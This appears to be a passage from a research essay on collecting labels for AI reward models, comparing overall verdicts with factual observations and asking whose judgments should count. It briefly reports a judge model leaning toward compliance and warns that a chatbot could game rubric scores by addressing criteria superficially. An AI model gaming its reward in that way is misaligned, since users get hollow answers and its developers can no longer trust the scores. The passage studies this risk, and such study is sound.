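Judge models' verdicts also tend not to show where people disagree. On MultiPref, a judge model picked a winner for 74% of the divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge favoured the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who trained on these verdicts would adopt a policy of favouring compliance without having chosen it.

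Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Binary* that a reward model trained on verdicts followed people's preferences less closely when a question had several good answers. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several good answers. The correlation was only 0.25 when questions of the second kind came from datasets the model had not trained on. That figure is based on just 34 pairs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

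They then changed the training loss to

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m), \qquad m = \frac{|j-5|}{5}$$

where j is how many of ten simulated judgments, all from a Llama 3 model, favoured one of the answers. If all ten agree, m is 1 and training pushes the two scores further apart. If they split evenly, m is 0. This raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, and from 0.25 to 0.38 on those from unfamiliar datasets. The gains are small, and they depend on a language model guessing correctly where people will disagree.

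### No vehicles in the park

A standard example of a dispute about terms in the philosophy of law is the 1958 debate between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller over a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording settles most cases. People may argue about bicycles and roller skates, but the rule plainly covers an ordinary car. Fuller asked about local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously doesn't cover it, because it poses none of the danger the rule exists to prevent. In his view, nobody can apply even a simple rule without considering its purpose.

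Their disagreement matters for labelling because an annotator can report whether something is a vehicle without knowing why the rule exists. If Fuller is right, that report is never enough to decide the case.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people apply such rules. In the first of four studies, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had annoyed its customers. They judged several borderline visitors and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each was a dog and whether it bothered anyone.

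| Brought into the restaurant | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? | Said the rule was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looks like a toy | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dead dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |

The quiet dog and the guide dog have almost the same ratings on both questions, yet nearly twice as many people thought the quiet dog broke the rule. A formula that used only these two observations would have to treat the dogs alike. People presumably made an exception because the guide dog's owner needed the dog, but the form had no question about need. If the restaurant had collected verdicts, it would have seen that something was missing and could have added that question.

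A second study tested four rules, including one against shoes in the house, and varied whether an action broke a rule's wording and whether it broke its purpose. When the action broke both, 93% of people called it a violation. The share was 62% when it broke only the wording (clean new shoes), 22% when it broke only the purpose (muddy bare feet), and 4% when it broke neither. Wording mattered more, as Hart would expect, but purpose still changed many verdicts. The park rule was the one exception, apparently because people did not count the toy car as a vehicle.

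The third study asked separate groups its questions about harder cases, such as a driver who dictates messages to a phone despite a law against texting while driving. Across 24 cases, verdicts correlated at 0.55 with judgments about the wording and at 0.61 with judgments about whether the person deserved blame. Those two sets of judgments correlated at only 0.28 with each other, so together they explain about half of the variation in verdicts. Some of the rest must be noise, because only about ten people answered each question about each case.

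In the fourth study, when people gave only a verdict, or a verdict and a judgment about the wording, they rated breaches of the wording and breaches of the purpose the same, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale. When they also had to say whether the person deserved blame, the rating for breaches of the wording rose to 4.6, while the rating for breaches of the purpose did not change. Asking about the wording had no detectable effect of this kind. A team that wants spontaneous verdicts can therefore probably ask about plain facts on the same form, but should leave moral questions off it.

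It is less clear which verdicts are better. Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations that fit their results. People may consider a rule's purpose part of the rule, in which case verdicts given without the blame question reflect the rule as people understand it. Or people may understand a rule purely as its wording but be reluctant to say that a blameless person broke it. In that case, asking about blame separately removes a distortion, and labels that report only whether the wording applies would be closer to the rule than verdicts given without the blame question.

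The result also holds when people compare cases in pairs. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of possible vehicles. They asked one group which was the better example of a vehicle, another which was the worse violation of the park rule, and a third which would be the bigger nuisance. Both the meaning of the rule's words and the intention behind the rule influenced the judgments about violations.

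### Rules for AI systems

The written principles that developers use to train AI systems contain much vaguer terms than "vehicle". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's principles for its chatbot, and had five open-weight models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in over 85%. One of the two required a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

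Unanimity is a strict test. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, they would fail to agree unanimously in half of the conversations. But 85% is too high to explain this way. A likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with either rule, and the judges had no instructions for those. For example, one judge may decide that help with a spreadsheet complies because it harms nobody, while another decides that it fails because it never mentions humanity.

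He and his colleagues tried two remedies. They told the judges how to read a rule, for example by its narrow wording or its broad purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but it worked better for some rules than for others. They also had a language model reword the rule. To measure the effect, they had one judge model apply each version of the rule under 12 reading instructions and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly.

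| Original rule: a response must... | Reworded rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe on them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.41 | 0.03 |

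(The table shortens the rules.) An entropy of 0.41 is equivalent to one of the 12 disagreeing with the rest in every conversation, so the new wording removed nearly all the disagreement.

Part of this consistency came from changing the rule. A history lesson that describes medieval torture without comment arguably breaks the original version of the first rule, because it does not oppose torture, but it complies with the new version. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but whether a chatbot must condemn cruelty or only avoid endorsing it is a question about values. The new wording also makes the judge's task closer to observation, because it is easier to check whether a text endorses torture than whether it opposes torture enough.

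As He and colleagues acknowledge, consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended. The third rule in the table also remains vague to a human reader. One model's 12 readings of it converged, but possibly on an interpretation that few people share.

### Facts first, then reasons, then a choice

Annotators can also record how they reached a conclusion, which shows where they disagree. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that uses short first-person videos of activities such as mowing a lawn to test whether AI models can work out what the person filming should do next. Annotators had to write down the visible facts first, then the reasons those facts supply, then every action those reasons support, before choosing one action. This order was meant to stop them from choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards.

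Two annotators worked independently on 20 of the clips:

| What they recorded | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Visible facts | 0.82 |
| Reasons | 0.91 |
| Reasonable actions | 0.81 |
| Chosen action | 0.61 |

Agreement was lowest on the final choice, as we would expect if people saw the same scene but weighed the same reasons differently. This fits the idea that disputes about values come last, but doesn't establish it. The sample was only twenty clips, and agreement on choices could be lower partly because two lists can overlap in part, while two choices must match exactly.

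Li and colleagues used these records to evaluate finished models, not to train a reward model. Collecting such detailed labels for training would also be slow. At 30 to 45 minutes per clip, one pass through the 190 human-annotated clips would take roughly 95 to 140 hours.

### Asking the public for criteria

If people disagree mainly about weights, a developer could ask them for the weights directly. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to divide opinion, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. After language models filtered out unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000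 criteria remained.

The dataset's full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another requires it to include the Islamic context. The core version has at most four criteria per prompt, which a language model and human reviewers selected because they were highly rated and compatible with each other.

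With the full list, an answer's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{met}} \bar w_j\, n_j^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

where the sum covers the criteria that the answer meets, w̄_j is the average rating of criterion j, and n_j is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated. With the core list, the score is simply the share of criteria met.

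Averaging the ratings hides disagreement, just as giving each answer a single reward does. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it. A developer can still find the split in the individual ratings, but couldn't with only a merged verdict on each answer.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 had not. They ranked three answers to each of 140 prompts from the dataset. The answer with the higher score was the one an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, for both versions of the rubric and both groups of people. When the team combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the match was closer:

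| Pairs in the same order as the crowd's ranking | Full list | Core list |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up study, new answers | 75% | 76% |
| Original study, original answers | 61% | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%. The four core criteria did as well as the full list on the new answers, which suggests that a few widely shared criteria contain most of the predictive information.

The figure of 60% for individual choices is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with each other. Hitzig and colleagues plot that agreement as a dotted line but do not state its value. It is not an upper limit on what a rubric can achieve, either. If a share q of people prefer the more popular answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability

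$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

while a rubric that always picks the popular answer matches an individual with probability q. With q at 0.7, people agree with each other 58% of the time and the perfect rubric agrees with them 70% of the time.

The two follow-up results allow a rough estimate of q, the chance that an individual chooses the popular answer. Suppose the rubric's scores match the popular answer in 75% of pairs, whether or not the vote was close, and match individuals' answers 61% of the time. Then 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.61, so q is about 0.72. On these assumptions, no scoring method could match individuals much more than 72% of the time, and the rubric's 61% is about halfway between guessing (50%) and that limit.

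The table's second row, from the appendix, gives reason for caution about the first. The scores did worse on the original answers, even though the people who wrote and rated the criteria had just read those answers. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are not directly comparable, because the original answers covered a wider range of scores. But in the follow-up, larger gaps in score made people's choices easier to predict, so a wider range should have helped.

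A likelier explanation is how the team made the new answers. One of the three was the crowd's original favourite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. The model wrote one to satisfy up to three further rubric criteria, which would raise its score. It wrote the other to improve general quality, without seeing the rubric. If people liked the additions made to meet the criteria, the scores would match their rankings more often than they would for answers not written to fit the rubric.

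CoVal still has a practical advantage over rankings, because readers can remove a criterion they disagree with and compare the responses again. One of its prompts comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. One that GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. If someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote this deletes the criterion, GPT-5-Thinking still leads three to two.

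The same example shows that criteria can be contestable too. The core list includes both a neutral tone without personal opinions and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would think these two criteria conflict, although the core list is supposed to contain only compatible ones. GPT-5-Chat received credit for the affirmation, but its answer leaves a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's beliefs. A strict checker would probably have withheld the point.

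The follow-up tested new answers and new people, but not new prompts. Each rubric applies to only one prompt, so a new moral question needs new criteria, written by people or by a model that has learned to write them. A reward model trained on rankings would score the new case without new criteria, though possibly badly. Hitzig and colleagues report no results for such a model on these prompts, so CoVal does not show whether criteria predict contested preferences better than verdicts do.

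### When labels transfer to new data

Research on image classifiers gives some support for training on observations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that such models were about as accurate as ordinary ones at identifying birds and grading arthritis. They could also be more accurate than ordinary models when the images changed, for example when birds appeared against unfamiliar backgrounds. A person could improve the final prediction by correcting a wrongly predicted feature, much as the clinic can correct a tick beside the dose limit.

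According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the part of the model that predicts features can also pass along other information about the image. Correcting several features at once sometimes increased the error, because the final step had come to rely on that extra information. Less of it can reach a rule that receives only yes/no values, but a neural network that turns features into a reward could come to rely on it in the same way.

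The transfer in these experiments also depends on each feature supporting the same label in new cases. A sparrow's markings identify it against any background, but whether "it is a dog" counts as a violation depends on the case. It does for a noisy pet, but about half of people say it doesn't for a guide dog. In contested cases like this, good observations will carry over, but the rule for combining them may not.

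For verdicts, there is now a mathematical account of when comparisons carry over. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that it depends on how well the training comparisons connect to the test cases and on how far apart the answers' true scores are. They define connectivity as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}$$

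where f and g are any two reward functions that the model could learn, and Δf is the difference in score that f gives to two compared answers. The numerator measures how differently f and g treat the training pairs. The denominator measures how much f − g varies between answers to the same test prompt. If two functions treat every training pair alike but rank the test answers differently, λ is zero and the training data cannot decide between them.

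If the correct answer is also the polite one in every pair the clinic collects, the pairs don't show whether the reward model should favor correctness or politeness. A curt but correct answer is therefore an edge case for the model, even though nobody at the clinic finds it hard to judge.

The accuracy of a reward model trained on comparisons is, with high probability, at least

$$\Pr\bigl(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\bigr) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}$$

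for any positive k. Here Δr* is the true difference in score between two test answers, and C shrinks as the training data grow. Contested pairs are difficult because their true differences are small. If people split 90 to 10, the Bradley–Terry difference is 2.2, and if they split 55 to 45, it is 0.2. For the guarantee to cover the closer pair, k has to be 11 times smaller, which makes the second term about 120 times larger.

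Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (forum replies) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
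| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, probably because its comparisons had more in common with the test. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, so connectivity is only a rough guide. Training on UltraFeedback predictably worked best for a test on UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these models would predict the judgments of a divided public.

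The theory gives a further reason to collect pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is warmer. But people tend to disagree about such pairs, so a filter for annotator agreement is likely to remove them.

### The missing comparisons

None of these studies trained one reward model on verdicts and another on observations about the same contested cases, then tested both on new ones. CoVal's design nearly allows this comparison, because the same people ranked the answers and rated the criteria. A team could train one model on the rankings and another on the criteria and ratings, then compare the models' predictions on held-out prompts. The second model would have to write its own criteria for those prompts, which is harder than applying criteria people wrote.

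The results would need to be reported separately for factual disputes and disputes about values, since an average could hide opposite effects. Observations ought to do better when annotators have the facts wrong, while verdicts ought to do better when the form omits something people care about, such as the need for a guide dog. In a factual dispute, the model should be judged against the truth, even if most annotators got it wrong. In a dispute about values, it should be judged on how well it predicts the way people divide, and whose views should count is a separate decision.

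There is also no evidence about what happens when a policy trains against either kind of reward on contested prompts. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on CoVal scores might learn to write long answers that address each criterion superficially. A chatbot trained on rankings might instead learn to avoid taking any position, if that offends the fewest people. A fair comparison would require equal annotator time for both methods, because someone can rank several sets of answers in the time it takes to write and rate a good list of criteria.

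## Who should decide how the facts are weighed?

Even a fair comparison of the two methods would show only which reward better predicts people's judgments, not whose judgment a chatbot should follow when people disagree. The choice of label partly settles that question in advance.

If the clinic collects verdicts, each annotator decides how much a correct dose limit matters compared with politeness, and the reward model learns a blend of those decisions. If it collects observations instead, annotators report only what each answer contains, and whoever writes the aggregation rule sets the weights. In the painkiller rubric, answer A won because of the weights alone, and an annotator who objected could have changed the result only by ticking a box falsely.

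Neither method gives the clinic or the annotators complete control. A clinic that collects verdicts still chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their answers. Annotators who fill in forms still decide whether "ask your pharmacist" counts as advice to see a doctor.

### Why follow an annotator's judgment?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might have for relying on annotators' judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, annotators may be an extension of the designers, judging cases as the designers would if they had time. A designer who disagrees with them can then overrule them. Second, annotators may be a source of evidence, because they know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Third, they may have authority as a representative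 group, rather like a small legislature. The designers then have reason to follow the group's decision even if they think it mistaken.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels or between annotators | Usually one yes or no |
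| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one yes or no |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

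An annotator's role matters most when a company decides how to handle disagreement. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else about a drug's dose limit is probably wrong. But if the question is how a chatbot should treat a family's religious beliefs, the dissenting view may be just the kind that a representative sample is meant to include. If the company drops people who hold such views from the pool, it is no longer consulting the public.

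Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and by proxy to OpenAI's. When they screened contractors, they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff. But they also told contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves it unclear whether the contractors should apply company policy, community standards or their own opinions.

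In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and did not filter the workers by agreement. Coyne classes the workers' judgments as evidence, because Anthropic chose them largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for being representative. This classification is debatable, since letting people decide what counts as harmful could also be a way of giving them authority.

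Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because if designers choose annotators who agree with them, those annotators cannot also be an independent check on the designers. He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company implies that experts or the public made a decision that it made itself. Some of the blame for any harm then appears to fall on people who had no control over the system.

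### Splitting the question up

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about the facts, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about a community's views. The company can decide the chatbot's tone itself, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. On political controversies, he thinks a representative group should have authority.

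Coyne's political example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but thinks refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. But somebody has to decide which questions belong in this category. If public controversy is enough to qualify a question, people could take a factual question away from experts just by disputing it loudly.

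Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne allows either extension or authority. Under extension, the company remains responsible and can't excuse a bad outcome by saying it deferred to others. Authority addresses the objection that a few designers should not decide such questions for everyone. But annotators have authority only if they are representative and, probably, only if the company agrees to be bound by their judgments.

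Splitting the labels also does not settle how much each dimension should count. Coyne acknowledges this and says the three roles apply to that question too. The clinic would still have to decide whether its managers, doctors or patients set the weight on politeness.

Coyne does not say which roles favour verdicts and which favour observations, so what follows is an inference from his account. Evidence about facts favours observations, because a pharmacist's preference for answer A mixes knowledge of the dose with taste in prose. Evidence about a community's views favours verdicts, because the developer wants to measure people's overall reaction. Extension favours observations when the designers can write down their priorities, because they can then control how the facts are weighed. If they can't, they need verdicts from people who judge as they do.

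A group with the right to decide must do the weighing, but it could do this by voting on the weights and letting others record the facts of each case, much as a legislature passes a law and leaves the facts to the courts. So its right to decide doesn't seem to require training reward models on its verdicts.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues for a similar division. When people rate replies to a user in a health crisis, their ratings combine what they want to happen to the user with a guess about what each reply would cause. Voting on rules has the same problem, because voters have to predict what the rules will do. The method therefore asks the public only for objectives, then uses expert knowledge to write rules that should achieve them. This protects the decision from the public's factual mistakes, but it gives much of the discretion back to the experts, because an objective like "keep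 the user safe" is compatible with both a blunt refusal and a long conversation.

### Choosing whose verdicts count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) still uses annotators' judgments but makes a developer choose whose to use. Its model learns to predict how each annotator would rate the toxicity of a new online comment from 0 to 4. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then repeatedly draws matching jurors from the dataset, predicts their ratings and reports the median jury's decision.

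It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and members of one group would rate it 0.8 on average while members of another would rate it 1.4. If a jury of 12 has four members from the second group, the average is 1.0 and the comment doesn't count as toxic. Replacing one member of the first group with a fifth from the second raises the average to 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic.

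Jury learning had an average error of 0.61 points when predicting one person's rating, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes a single prediction for everyone. The standard classifier's error was higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62).

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The annotators behind the original dataset formed an implicit jury that was 74% White. The moderators gave non-White jurors about three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share of the implicit jury. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

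Coyne cites jury learning as an example of authority. That seems generous, because the developer chooses the jurors and nobody consults the people whose votes the system predicts. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors explicit, but the choice stays with the developer unless the affected community takes part, as Gordon and colleagues suggest.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of raters can matter for chatbots. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good answer was. One model fell seven places in the ranking when only participants in Asia counted, and another rose seven when only those in Africa did.

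Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 White Americans tended to be slightly better for the US population on average than models chosen by a representative 100, but worse for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was the favourite of only 45% of the US participants who saw it, usually alongside three others, so whichever model a developer picks, most people would have preferred a different one.

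### Asking the public for the rule

The public can also supply the rule itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a representative sample of Americans contributed the written principles used to train a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that such principles are often too vague to guide an answer, citing "The AI should always do the right thing".

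Their alternative is a "moral graph", which they built at the Meaning Alignment Institute with input from 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how ChatGPT should answer a divisive question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then asked follow-up questions to find the value behind the reply. It wrote up that value as a card, which the participant could edit. Participants also read short machine-written stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph gained a link from the first value to the second that applied only to that kind of situation.

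For example, participants thought that a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to encourage a child's curiosity has become wiser. This amounts to ranking a rubric's criteria separately for each context, which partly answers the particularists' objection to fixed weights. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that disagreement about which value was wiser eliminated only 2 of 71 possible links. The format may explain some of this agreement, since a story in which someone realises that a new value covers everything they need encourages the reader to agree. Participants also judged the process rather than a model trained on the graph, and the institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

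PRISM gives another reason to be cautious about asking people for weights in advance. Participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in general, and later rated how much each had mattered in a particular conversation. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. The models and topics may partly explain this, but a public vote on weights could still produce a rule that the voters would not follow themselves.

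Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could negotiate the weights on people's behalf. Each agent interviewed the person it represented and then joined other agents in dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. A person's influence was the overlap between the budget they wanted, p, and the group's final budget, g:

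$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Someone who wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and got four equal shares would score 80. In almost 6,000 discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those built on four other models. A patient with a better or pushier agent could therefore have more influence than other patients. Most of the 746 human participants preferred to join the discussion themselves, though they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI system.

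### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

A company can collect the public's judgments without giving up the final decision. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), members of the public ranked answers and rated criteria, as in CoVal. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This agreement is only a rough measure of support for the Spec, because GPT-5 Thinking had learned about human preferences in training.

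Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe three outcomes. OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying that it needed more research and product work. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults, as O'Brien reported in *Dating chatbot expert* (2025).

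OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Participants judged each conversation in isolation, and a persuasive message that looks harmless on its own could be dangerous if a campaign sent a million versions of it. But participants never got to reconsider their views in light of that risk or see the final proposals. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated them as evidence about public opinion and kept the authority for itself. It was open about this, so a charge of responsibility laundering is hard to sustain.

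*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) criticizes an earlier OpenAI project whose teams included the Meaning Alignment Institute. It reports that many teams felt OpenAI was not very interested in their results, and argues that consultation is "participatory in name only" if a model's owners decide its purpose beforehand.

### Hidden authors and hidden majorities

The main political objection to observations is that the result looks like a measurement. A clinic can tell a patient that answer B scored 0.37 without revealing that somebody decided how much politeness should count. Before setting any weights, the author also chooses which criteria to list. If none of them covers whether the patient can afford to see a doctor, cost won't affect the score, even if every annotator fills in the form perfectly.

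Verdicts can also hide a choice about how much weight each group of people gets. Suppose 100 people compare a short reply with a longer one that explains the liver risk. Eighty are healthy, and 75% of them prefer the short reply. The other 20 have liver disease, and 90% of them prefer the warning. Overall, the short reply wins by 62 to 38, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices will score it about 0.5 higher. If the two groups counted equally, the warning would win with 57.5%. Whoever recruited the 100 people decided how much each group counted, perhaps without realising it.

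Each problem has a partial remedy. A clinic that collects verdicts can keep every annotator's choice along with relevant background, as PRISM does, so that others can tally the choices again. A clinic that uses a rule can publish the criteria, the weights, and who chose them and why. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that written principles are easier to argue about than crowdworkers' opaque choices, and the same is true of published rules. The paper also points out that principles chosen by a majority govern the model even when its users disagree with them.

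Publishing the weights does not give the people they affect a say in setting them. A patient with liver disease may be able to read that a warning about the disease has a weight of 0.7 but have no way to get it raised.
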